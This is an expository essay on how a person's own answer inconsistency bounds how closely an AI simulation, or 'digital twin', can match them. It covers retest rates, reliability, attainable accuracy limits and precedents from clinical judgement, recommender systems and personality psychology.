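# A person's own inconsistency as the limit on how closely a model can match them

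## What it means for a person to be inconsistent, and how likeness is scored

A simulation of a person, often called a digital twin, is an AI language model that answers questions as a particular real person would. Researchers give the model information about the person, from a few demographic facts to the transcript of a long interview, and compare its answers with the person's own. This comparison is complicated by the fact that people do not always give the same answers when asked again. Suppose a respondent named Ruth answers ten survey questions on a Monday, using a scale from 1 to 5. Two weeks later she answers them again and changes two answers, one up by a point and one down by a point. A simulation that matches eight of her Monday answers and misses the other two by a point each has matched them as closely as Ruth did herself.

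Ruth repeats 80% of her earlier answers, which is her retest rate. The retest ratio is the simulation's score divided by this rate, here 0.80 / 0.80 = 1. In a real study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart, and repeated 79.5% of their answers. Simulations that drew on both the interviews and other survey answers matched 72.8%, a retest ratio of about 0.92. Random guessing on the same questions gets 35% right, so the baseline ratio is 0.44 rather than zero.

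### Why the same person answers differently

A person's answer can change with time, mood, framing and context. Time matters when Ruth loses her job during the fortnight and then thinks worse of the economy. Mood matters when she has slept badly and marks everything a little lower. Framing is the wording of the choice, so a medical programme appeals to her more when it is described as saving 200 of 600 people than when it is described as letting 400 of them die. Context is whatever surrounds the question, so her guess at the number of countries in Africa moves toward an unrelated number mentioned in the previous question.

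A retest captures only the sources of inconsistency that the researchers allow to vary. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans some 500 questions over several weeks and then repeated 88 of them, including classic experiments on framing and on how an irrelevant number sways people's answers. Each participant saw the same version of each experiment both times, so the retest rate of 81.72% reflects time, mood and chance, but not how much a different wording would have changed the same people's answers.

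The framing experiment also shows how a simulation can resemble people in general without resembling anyone in particular. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations of these participants closely reproduced the size of the human framing effect. But after subtracting the average for each version of the question, the correlation between people's answers and those of their own simulations was near zero. Individual fidelity is how closely a simulation's answers match those of the one person it stands for. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) give a simple test of the difference, which is to shuffle the simulated answers to a question among the participants. The average and the spread stay exactly the same, but every prediction is now assigned to the wrong person.

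### The part that recurs and the part that does not

Suppose Ruth answered the same question a hundred times, with her memory wiped after each answer. She might say "agree" 70 times, "neither" 25 times and "disagree" 5 times. These proportions are her answer distribution for that question. A survey takes one draw from this distribution and a retest takes a second. We can learn very little from two draws about her distribution on any single question, but we can learn more by combining draws from many people and many questions.

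The usual way to use them is to split each answer into pieces. Start with the average answer to the question, and call the rest the person's deviation. The deviation has a stable part *s*, which recurs from one occasion to the next, and noise *e*, which does not. On two occasions the deviations are *s* + *e*₁ and *s* + *e*₂. If the noise on one occasion has nothing to do with the noise on the other, or with *s*, the only thing the two answers share is *s*. Their correlation is then

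Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*e*)),

provided the noise is equally large both times. This fraction is the reliability of the answers: the share of their variance that comes back when the question is repeated.

Ahn and colleagues estimated it on 49 of the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, which participants had answered twice, a median of about four weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.612, so about 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable and about 39% was noise. They also measured shifts in a person's overall level between occasions, as might happen after a bad night's sleep. Those shifts accounted for only 1.3 of the 39 percentage points, and nearly all the noise came from answers to individual questions changing separately.

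Whether a change in someone's answers counts as noise depends on what information the predictor has. A predictor with the information that Ruth lost her job may correctly predict her gloomier answer on the economy, and for that predictor the change is not noise. A retest alone cannot distinguish such changes from noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) takes some of its human benchmark from a General Social Survey panel with two years between interviews. It treats the resulting correlation as a lower bound on how reliable people are, because some respondents will really have changed their minds between interviews.

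No single number describes how consistent a person is. Reliability and the retest rate are easy to confuse, but one can be high while the other is low. If nearly everyone answers "yes" to a question on both occasions, the retest rate is close to 100%, but reliability may still be low because the few people who answer differently may be different people each time. The retest rate also depends on the instrument. Among 200 participants whom Park and colleagues examined more closely, people gave the same answer two weeks later on 80% of General Social Survey questions, 58% of items in a standard personality questionnaire, and 53% of choices in economic games for real money. Yet scores built from the same personality items correlated at 0.88 between the two occasions. Each score averages several items, which cancels much of the noise, and a one-point change in an answer lowers a correlation less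 than it lowers a count of identical answers.

Simulations are mostly more consistent than people. When Park and colleagues ran their combined simulations a second time, 95% of the survey answers were the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that 23 of 31 language models were at least as consistent as a published human benchmark. A model that gives the same answers every time can still be wrong about how Ruth would answer.

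### Four scores on one set of answers

The table covers four of Ruth's ten questions, including the two her simulation missed, and adds three more invented people, each with their own simulation. Each cell gives the person's Monday answer followed by the simulated one. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement with the statement.

| | Family comes first | Politicians listen | My work matters | Strangers are honest | Correlation across questions |
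|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 / 5 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 0.99 |
| Omar | 4 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 0.98 |
| Ines | 5 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 0.85 |
| Karl | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 0.84 |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Exact agreement is the share of answers that are identical, here 8 of the table's 16 cells, or 50%. Average error measures how far apart the answers are. Every miss in the table is by one point, so the average error is half a point. The ends of the scale are four points apart, so this is 12.5% of the scale. Researchers usually subtract this fraction from one and call the result accuracy, here 87.5%. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) uses this formula to score ratings of advertisements, and Toubia and colleagues use it for their numerical questions.

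Accuracy of this kind tends to look high. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, ran 19 new studies on people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and on their simulations. The simulations had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for answers drawn at random from the scale.

The last column of the table shows how closely each person's simulated answers rise and fall with their real ones from question to question. The bottom row shows, for each question, whether the simulation predicts higher answers for the people who answered higher. On these sixteen pairs of answers, the first correlation is very high and the second is zero. All four people and their simulations put family near the top of the scale and politicians near the bottom, which is enough to produce a high correlation across questions. The simulated answers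 don't distinguish Ruth from Omar. An item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer to each question for everyone, would also do very well in the last column, though it contains no information about any individual.

Real data show much the same pattern. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both correlations for several models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they fell within the range of a random baseline. Correlations across the questions for one person were medium to large.

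In the economic games of Park and colleagues, the ranking of the simulations reverses depending on how the correlation is computed. When each person's five choices were correlated with the five simulated ones, simulations built from demographic facts scored 0.56 and those built from a short self-description scored 0.57, while those built from interviews, surveys or both scored 0.45 to 0.50. When the correlation was computed across people within a single game, the first two scored 0.04 and 0.02, and those using interviews or surveys scored 0.10 to 0.11. The participants' own retest scored 0.90 by the first method and 0.44 by the second. The first method gives higher numbers largely because some games draw larger amounts than others from people in general. For this reason, Peng and colleagues, who report an average correlation of about 0.20, warn that their figure does not measure the same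 quantity as the higher ones from Park and colleagues.

For a claim about a specific person, the correlation across people is the more informative of the two, but neither correlation reflects a constant error. A simulation that put every answer one point too low would correlate perfectly with the real answers. Average error would reveal that mistake, but it is rather insensitive to how well the simulation tells people apart. For example, when Peng and colleagues replaced demographic descriptions with full personal records, the correlation across people for one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

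A retest ratio is only as informative as the score used to compute it. Ruth's two changed answers lower her exact agreement by 20 points, but across ten questions they amount to an average error of 5% of the scale. Her retest rate over the same fortnight is therefore 80% by exact agreement and 95% by average error. Park and colleagues call the ratio normalized accuracy, while Ahn and colleagues use that term for the average-error score itself. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes the Twin-2K-500 simulations as reaching 87.7% of the "human ceiling". "Ceiling" is a loose term for the retest rate, which differs from the attainable limit, the best score any predictor could reach against one answer from the person, because the person's second answer adds its own noise.

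### What is in dispute

Two questions recur in the debate. The first is how to build the retest baseline. The length of the wait, whether the wording and surrounding questions stay fixed, and the choice of score can each change the figure that the simulation is measured against. The second is whether a model can fall inside a person's noise and still differ from that person systematically. Ruth's own two changes went in opposite directions, while her simulation's two misses, as the table shows, were both too low. Two misses are too few to show a systematic difference, since chance alone would put both on the same side half the time. Two hundred misses on the same side would be strong evidence of one, even though the retest ratio could still be exactly 1.

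Researchers who divide a simulation's score by the retest rate treat the person's own retest as the fair standard, on the reasoning that nobody can expect a simulation to agree with Ruth more often than she agrees with herself. Three other views challenge that standard. One is that a good model can beat the retest by always giving the answer she is most likely to give. Another is that the variation is part of the person, so a faithful simulation should vary its answers on the questions where hers vary. The last is that a model can score within the noise and still differ from her systematically, in a direction that shows only over many answers.

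## The view that a good model can beat the retest

A retest compares one noisy answer with another. If Ruth answers a question twice, chance can shift either answer or both, and so produce a mismatch. A model that always predicts her most frequent answer adds no noise, so it is wrong only when her answer that day differs from her usual one.

Ruth says "yes" to a certain yes-or-no question 85% of the time. Her two answers agree if both are "yes", with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, or if both are "no", with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so her retest rate is 74.5%. A model that always predicts "yes" is right 85% of the time, which gives it a retest ratio of 1.14. The attainable limit is 85%, because no predictor can do better without information about the particular day.

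### Exact agreement

The same reasoning works for any number of possible answers. Let Ruth give them with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and let *M* be the largest of these. She repeats an answer with probability

*R* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …,

while the best single guess succeeds with probability *M*. A predictor that spreads its guesses over several answers gets a weighted average of the *p*'s, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them.

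Each term *p*ᵢ² in *R* is at most *M* × *p*ᵢ, and the *p*'s add up to 1, so *R* is at most *M*. *M*² is one of the terms that add up to *R*, so *M*² is at most *R*. The attainable limit *M* therefore lies between the retest rate *R* and its square root. These bounds also hold for averages over many questions and people, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. For the 79.5% retest rate on the General Social Survey, the limit is between 79.5% and about 89%.

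Where the best possible score falls within this range depends on how the inconsistency is spread over the questions. Suppose that in one survey Ruth always gives the same answer to 59% of the questions and picks at random between two answers on the other 41%. She repeats 59% + 20.5% = 79.5% of her answers, and the best model also gets 79.5%, because no model can predict a random choice between two answers more than half the time. In a second survey she is equally inconsistent on every question, giving her usual answer 88.4% of the time and the alternative 11.6%. Her retest rate is again 79.5%, but the best model now gets 88.4% by always predicting her usual answer. A simulation that scored 79.5% would have no room to improve in the first survey but could gain almost nine points in the second.

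The simulations by Park and colleagues had a retest ratio of 0.92 but reached only 82% of the top of the General Social Survey range. Their score was also below the bottom of that range, so they did not beat the retest. The argument in this section is about what a better model could do.

The limit depends on both the people and the questions. Bergner, Halpin and Vie derived it in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering* (2023) for test questions that students get either right or wrong. When the difficulty of the questions suited the students, even a predictor that had the exact probability of success for every student on every question would be right only 73% of the time. When the questions were much too easy or much too hard, the limit rose to 98%. In one set of simulated data, their best model came within about two percentage points of a limit of 77%,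 though its score would look mediocre against a standard of 100%.

Inter-annotator agreement in machine learning is closely related to the retest. It measures how often two people who label the same data choose the same label, and researchers commonly treat it as the highest score a model could reach. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports simulations in which a model agrees with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, especially when the annotators are noisy and classify by somewhat different rules. The retest compares one person's answers on two days instead of two people's answers, but in both cases a noisy answer is a poor predictor of another noisy answer.

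### Correlation and squared error

With correlation the retest fixes the limit exactly, if each deviation is again a stable part *s* plus independent noise *e*. The best predictor gives *s* itself. The covariance of *s* with *s* + *e* is Var(*s*), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

Var(*s*) / √(Var(*s*) × (Var(*s*) + Var(*e*))) = √(Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*e*))).

The expression under the last root is the reliability. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.64, the best possible model's predictions correlate with either set of answers at 0.80.

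This is a special case of a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. The correlation between two noisy measures equals the correlation between their stable parts, multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by that square root to estimate what it would be without noise. In a retest both measures are noisy, so the factor of 0.80 applies twice, which gives 0.64. It applies only once if a model always gives the same prediction, so the limit is 0.80. A simulation whose answers change from run to run has a lower limit, though averaging several runs removes most of the loss.

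Ahn and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.612, which puts the attainable limit at its square root, about 0.78. The difference between the retest correlation and the limit matters most when a simulation is weak. In the economic games of Park and colleagues, the simulations' best correlation across people was 0.11. That is a quarter of the retest correlation of 0.44, but only a sixth of the attainable limit of about 0.66.

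Ruth's two answers to the same question differ by *e*₁ − *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the noise in each answer. If the two errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average squared difference between the answers is 2σ². A model that predicts her average answer has an average squared error of σ², because only the answer it is compared with is noisy. The retest's average squared error is therefore exactly twice that of the best model.

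If a model's prediction differs from Ruth's average answer by *b*, its expected squared error is σ² + *b*². It beats the retest as long as *b* is smaller than σ, so a model can beat the retest even if it consistently errs in one direction. For example, if her answers typically scatter by 0.6 points around their average, a model that always predicts 0.5 points below that average still has a smaller expected squared error than her own second answer.

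The best prediction also depends on how it is scored. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, point out that a person's average answer is the best prediction under squared error, while the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, is best under absolute error. For exact agreement, the most frequent answer is best. The table applies this to the question on which Ruth says "agree" (4 on the five-point scale) 70% of the time, "neither" (3) 25% and "disagree" (2) 5%.

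| Score | Ruth's second answer | Best model | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 55.5% | 70% | 4, the most frequent answer |
| Average absolute error | 0.515 points | 0.35 points | 4, the median |
| Average squared error | 0.655 | 0.3275 | 3.65, the average |

A model that predicts 3.65 never exactly matches Ruth's answer, because she can only tick whole numbers. The best model by one score can therefore be the worst by another, so anyone who reports a limit has to say which score it applies to.

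The retest's average absolute error is between one and two times that of the best model. It is at most twice as large because the distance between two answers is never more than the sum of their distances from the median. The same limits apply to the error rate when answers are scored by exact agreement, since two answers can differ only if at least one of them differs from the most frequent answer. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had a retest accuracy of 81.72%, so their inconsistency produced an error of about 18.3 points. The best model's error would be at least half of that, which puts the highest attainable accuracy between 81.7% and 90.9%. The figure of 87.7% of the "human ceiling" in *Mind the Gaps* could therefore be as little as 79% of what a predictor could attain.

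### What memory and real change do to the result

These derivations assume that the two answers are independent draws from the same answer distribution, but memory makes the answers dependent. Suppose that on the 85% question Ruth remembers her earlier answer half the time and repeats it. Her retest rate becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.745, or about 87%, which is above the 85% that the best model can reach. If she remembers more than about 41% of the time, no model can beat her retest. A mood that lasts through both sessions has a similar effect, because it pushes both answers the same way.

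Real change has the opposite effect and lowers agreement on the retest. Imagine that Ruth says "yes" with probability 85% in the first week and, after losing her job, with probability 15% in the second. Her two answers agree only 25.5% of the time, and the square root of that is about 50%. But a model that predicts "yes" for the first week is right 85% of the time. The attainable limit can therefore be above the square root of the retest because of real change, or below the retest itself because of memory. When real change lowers the retest correlation, Spearman's correction gives a score that is too high, sometimes higher than 1.

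The limit can also rise when the predictor has more information. A model that has Ruth's other answers from the same Monday might detect that she is marking everything low and lower its remaining predictions. But the shifts of this kind that Ahn and colleagues measured were too small for a model to gain much from them.

### Models that diagnosed better than the clinicians they copied

The idea that a model of a person can outperform the person is much older than language models. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire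 scores with the weights chosen to reproduce that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the diagnoses to fit the models.

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnosis at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the models did better than the psychologist they were built to match. To test the models on new cases, Goldberg built each one from a tenth of the patients and compared it with its psychologist on the other nine tenths. The model still did better in 72% of the comparisons. Among the patients from one of the seven sources, however, the psychologists' correlation was 0.20 and their models' only 0.13.

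Goldberg's explanation is that people have bad days. Boredom, tiredness and distraction make a clinician rate the same profile differently at different times, and these fluctuations can only reduce accuracy. The model keeps the clinician's way of weighing the evidence and discards the fluctuations, along with anything valuable in the clinician's thinking that a weighted sum cannot express. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work on judgement puts the two effects side by side:

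clinician's accuracy = model's accuracy × *R* + remainder,

where *R* is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the model's predictions of them, and the remainder is valid judgement that the model misses. With the typical figures, 0.31 × 0.77 is about 0.24. The remainder adds about 0.05, which brings the total close to the observed 0.28. The clinicians did have some insight that their models lacked, but inconsistency cost them more than the insight was worth.

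The average rating of all 29 psychologists gives this account some support. It correlated with the diagnosis at 0.35, better than the typical model, and a linear model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This is what we would expect if averaging had already removed most of the noise, leaving little for a model to remove. But averaging across people also cancels each psychologist's peculiar ideas about the test, so the result does not show the effect of removing noise alone.

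The gain may also come from the linear form itself. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, showed that linear formulas with crude weights, even equal ones, also predict outcomes better than clinical intuition does. In Goldberg's own data, a formula that added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others correlated with the diagnosis at 0.44, higher than any psychologist or any model of one. If a weighted sum suits the problem, forcing a clinician's judgement into that form will improve it whether or not the clinician is noisy. However, an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg recounts, supports the noise explanation. They trained people on a task whose correct rule was deliberately not a weighted sum, and a linear model of one participant still did better than the participant, at 0.89 against 0.84.

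Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) collected results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. On average, people's judgements correlated with the correct answers at 0.55, and the predictions of linear models of the same people correlated at 0.64. The models' advantage was larger where people were less consistent and smaller where they had more expertise. The published version (2008) covers a somewhat different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

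Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 figure from summary statistics for each task, and they acknowledge that only predictions on new cases can properly test such models. They also measured consistency by how well a linear model fit a person's judgments, so someone who applied a complicated rule perfectly consistently would count as inconsistent. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, a later review of 31 studies, criticizes earlier meta-analyses for not correcting for measurement error and other features of study design, which may have distorted their averages.

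All of these results measure accuracy against the diagnosis or some other correct answer. They do not show that a model agreed with a clinician's first reading more often than the clinician's own second reading did. A simulation of Ruth has to match her own answers, noise included, because there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. A model that removes her noise will still miss the answers that the noise changed.

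Goldberg's paper also reports, in a summary of ten years of research, that for many kinds of clinical decision a simple linear equation predicts a judge's responses with a correlation about equal to the judge's reliability. These equations therefore had a retest ratio of about 1. They were still short of the limit set by Spearman's formula, which is the square root of the reliability. For example, a judge with a reliability of 0.64 is predictable up to 0.80. The formula also gives a lower bound on reliability for the 29 psychologists, who did not rate the patients twice. Their models correlated with their ratings at 0.77 on average, and a psychologist with that figure must have had a reliability of at least 0.77², or 0.59.

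### The "magic barrier" in film ratings

Researchers who build recommender systems, which use past ratings to suggest films or products, face the same problem as those who build simulations. They predict how many stars a person will give a film, but people rate the same film differently at different times, as Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995) found in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*. Herlocker and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, noticed that many new algorithms had similar errors, about 0.73 on a five-point scale. They speculated that the field was approaching a "magic barrier", beyond which natural variation in people's ratings would prevent much further improvement.

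*Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) defines this limit mathematically. It treats each rating as the person's expected rating of that film plus noise that averages zero. A perfect system predicts the expected rating, so its average squared error equals the average variance of the noise. The square root of that average, called the magic barrier, expresses the lowest attainable squared error in stars. Any algorithm that appears to do better has probably fitted the noise in its test data.

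To estimate the barrier, researchers asked users of the German film site Moviepilot to rate films again, and 306 users supplied 6,299 second ratings. For each pair of ratings, their method calculates the mean squared distance from the pair's average. If the ratings differ by *d*, each lies *d*/2 from their average, so the method returns *d*²/4. The expected value of *d*² is twice the noise variance, so the method gives half the variance on average and puts the barrier about 29% too low. The correct estimate from two ratings is *d*²/2. Using *d*² itself as the noise variance treats the retest as the limit and puts the barrier about 41% too high.

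More repetitions make the estimate more reliable. Jasberg and Sizov had 67 people rate five film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers mixed in to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. The rating changed at least once in 213 of the 335 person-trailer pairs. For those 213, the barrier was 0.73 stars on a five-star scale. Counting the unchanged pairs as noise-free would lower it to about 0.58.

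Jasberg and Sizov then applied the scatter from this experiment to the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict how Netflix customers rated films. They estimated the barrier at 0.67 stars. The winning entry had an error of 0.86, so they concluded that there was still room for an improvement of about 20%. With that much noise in each rating, two ratings of the same film by the same customer would typically differ by 0.67 × √2, or 0.95 stars. If the estimate is right, the winning entry had already predicted customers' ratings better than a second rating by the same customers would have.

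This is close to a real case of a model beating the retest, but it relies on a noise estimate from outside Netflix. If the noise at Netflix were nearer the lower figure of 0.58 stars, a person's two ratings of the same film would typically differ by 0.83, and the winning entry would fall slightly short of the retest. Ratings of short trailers by a few dozen people in one experiment are weak evidence about the noise in millions of ratings of whole films.

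In a later paper, *Dealing with Uncertainties in User Feedback*, Jasberg and Sizov (2018) argue that noise also makes it hard to rank systems near the barrier. Their example is two algorithms with errors of 0.8647 and 0.8800 on Netflix data, which they think could be draws from the same distribution. That is hard to reconcile with their earlier estimate that the barrier for the Netflix test set has a standard deviation of only 0.0007. Two systems tested on the same ratings also share much of the noise, so the difference between their errors is easier to measure than either error alone. The warning is sounder for small studies, where a simulation can score above or below the retest by luck.

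### The retest as a reference point

Defenders of the retest can accept all of this and keep using the retest rate, provided they stop calling it a maximum. The rate can be calculated from the data, while the attainable limit for exact agreement depends on answer distributions that nobody observes directly. The retest rate also helps a company that asked Ruth about its products last month decide whether to reuse her old answers or run a simulation, because it measures how well the old answers would match her current ones.

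Ruth's past answers predict her next one better when there are more of them. If she has answered a question *k* times before, the average of those answers predicts her next one with a squared error of σ² × (1 + 1/*k*). One earlier answer gives 2σ², the ordinary retest, while four give 1.25σ². More answers also improve exact agreement. On the 85% question, the majority of three earlier answers matches her next answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a single earlier answer. So a model that beats the retest need not have any special insight into Ruth, and may predict her no better than a few extra questionnaires would.

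The reply is weaker when researchers turn the retest into a ratio and read 1 as a perfect score. In the two surveys with the same 79.5% retest rate, a simulation with a ratio of 1 had nothing left to learn in one survey but was almost nine points short of the limit in the other. Printing the simulation's score beside the retest rate and the range for the limit would be more informative. For the General Social Survey simulations, these figures would be 72.8%, 79.5% and at most 89%. For correlations, dividing by the square root of the reliability removes the problem, as long as the effects of memory and real change are small.

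The retest rate is exactly the score to expect from a model that reproduces a person's inconsistency. Suppose a model imitates Ruth by answering the 85% question at random, with "yes" 85% of the time and "no" 15% of the time. It agrees with any one of her answers with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 74.5%, the same rate at which she agrees with herself. A model that says "yes" every time scores 85%, although Ruth would not answer that way.

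## The view that the variation is part of the person

A model that always says "yes" predicts Ruth's answers to the 85% question as well as any model can, but Ruth says "no" about one time in seven. People who think the variation is part of the person count those "no" answers as a fact about her. They describe a person by how often they give each answer and which circumstances change that, and they expect a faithful simulation to reproduce both. Psychologists developed this position during a long argument over whether personality exists at all, decades before anyone simulated people with language models.

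### Behaviour as a distribution

The argument started from very low correlations between people's behavior in different situations. In a study published in 1929, Theodore Newcomb collected daily records on 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much of the time each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, as Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*. Boys who talked more than others at dinner were barely more talkative elsewhere.

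Some psychologists concluded that traits do not exist. Others replied that single observations are noisy and that a person's average would reveal the trait. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, about 84 per person. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels were highly stable.

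In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Fleeson argues that both sides of the debate were right, because a personality is a distribution of behaviours and not a single level. In the studies behind this claim, participants rated their current behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks, for example how extraverted they were being on a scale from 1 to 7. One person's ratings typically varied more than the averages of different people did. But people's averages in one week correlated with their averages in another at about 0.9.

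These two findings fit together. If single ratings correlate at *r*, the averages of *n* ratings correlate at

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

provided the momentary ups and downs are independent. *r* is also the share of the variance that lies between people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* quotes earlier findings of 0.18 to 0.33 for this share in momentary behaviour and feeling. With *r* = 0.25 and five ratings a day for a week, the formula gives 0.92. A single rating is therefore a poor guide to the next one, while a week's average is an excellent guide to the next week's.

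The stable share depends a lot on who is asked and about what. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports 54% to 67% for inner experiences and 31% to 55% for behaviour. *Day-To-Day Affect is Surprisingly Stable* reports a third to a half for the daily moods of a representative sample of Germans. All of these figures come from ordinary life, where the situation changes between ratings. Ruth's retest repeats the same questionnaire, so the figures don't show how much of her inconsistency on it is meaningful.

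### If-then patterns

A distribution of someone's behaviour leaves out the situations in which each behaviour occurs. Mischel's example is two men who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to those with power over him, and the other does the reverse. Simulations that matched each man's overall distribution would be identical, and could be wrong about both men on almost every occasion.

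Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, call such regularities if-then patterns: if the situation is A, the person does X, but if it is B, the person does Y. Their evidence comes from another summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, an average of 167 hours per child. To find which situations mattered, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe other children, then looked at the qualifications in those descriptions ("when someone teases him about his glasses"). They chose five situations: a peer teasing the child, a peer approaching in a friendly way, and an adult praising, warning or punishing the child.

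For each situation, the researchers measured how far a child's verbal aggression was above or below the average for all the children. This removed the situation's average effect. If only traits and noise were left, the remaining variation in a child's profile, meaning their scores across the five situations, would be random. To test this, the researchers split each child's encounters into two samples and correlated the profiles from each. Child 9 was far more aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89, while child 28's correlated at 0.49.

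Mischel and Shoda present the two children as illustrations, and a correlation of 0.49 over five points could easily be due to chance. But the test is sound and applies directly to simulations. A reaction to circumstances is part of the person if it recurs when the circumstances recur. Mischel accepts that much of the variation is random and claims only that it contains stable patterns.

### How stable a person's own variation is

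If variation is part of the person, people should differ in how much they vary, and those differences should last. Fleeson's earlier paper, *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), reports three studies in which the amount of variation was a stable characteristic of each participant, as was the shape of the distribution. People whose extraversion varied more also reacted more strongly to cues for extraversion.

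Among the older adults, how much each person varied in three kinds of experience correlated at 0.67 to 0.82 from one week to the next, compared with 0.93 to 0.96 for each person's average. For variation in mood, the correlations in Eid and Diener (1999) and Penner and colleagues (1994) ranged from 0.46 to 0.90 over periods of up to two months.

The evidence is much weaker over a year. In *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, Shryock, Condon and Weston used two studies in which participants reported their emotions in several bursts. People's average emotions reached a one-year correlation of 0.50 with about 14 observations per person. The amount of variation in their emotions took about 42 observations to reach the same correlation, and for many emotions it never did.

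The difficulty is partly statistical, because a standard deviation estimated from *n* observations has a typical error of about 1/√(2*n*) of its own size if the observations are roughly normal. That is 19% for 14 observations and 11% for 42, which can easily hide modest differences between people. The apparent stability of a person's variability may also partly reflect their average, since people who always answer near one end of the scale will show little variation each time they are measured. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone whose average is *m* cannot have a variance above (*m* − 1) × (5 − *m*). A person who averages 1.2 therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.87, while one who averages 3 can reach 2.

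How much a person's answers vary is a real characteristic of that person over weeks, but it is doubtful whether this holds over a year. Either way, two answers from Ruth cannot show whether she is unusually changeable. A simulation would need dozens of her answers, or an estimate based on people like her.

### Answers put together on the spot

For survey opinions, the best-known account of this kind is *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). Zaller and Feldman argue there that most people have a mix of considerations for and against most issues, rather than a finished opinion, and answer from whichever ones come to mind when the interviewer asks.

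Suppose Ruth has ten considerations about raising a local tax, seven for it and three against. Each time she is asked, she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. She will support the tax 82% of the time, and two independent answers will agree 70% of the time, although her considerations have not changed. If the previous question always reminds her of one of the objections, she will support the tax only when the other two considerations are both favourable, which happens 58% of the time. The same mixture of considerations produces both her inconsistency and her sensitivity to the previous question.

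Zaller and Feldman tested the idea on a national sample interviewed twice in 1987, about a month apart. Respondents also said what had come to mind as they answered. Those whose remarks supported both sides changed their answers more often. The account predicts this, but the remarks may be justifications that people thought of afterwards. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* also examines how people construct their answers, in this case on personality tests.

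In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Participants chose between the bets and later priced each one separately. Of 173 participants, 127 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so random error cannot explain the result. The same person prefers one bet when choosing and the other when pricing. Slovic later concluded that people often construct a preference as they state it.

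That experiment compares each person with themselves, but many of the classic demonstrations compare groups. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave two groups different versions of the medical problem described earlier. Of those who read the version about lives saved, 72% preferred the certain outcome to a gamble, compared with 22% of those who read the version about deaths. Stanovich and West (1998) gave the same students both versions. Most chose consistently, and most of those who switched did so in the predicted direction. People who see both versions may notice the connection and make their answers match, so this design probably understates how much wording affects a person who sees only one.

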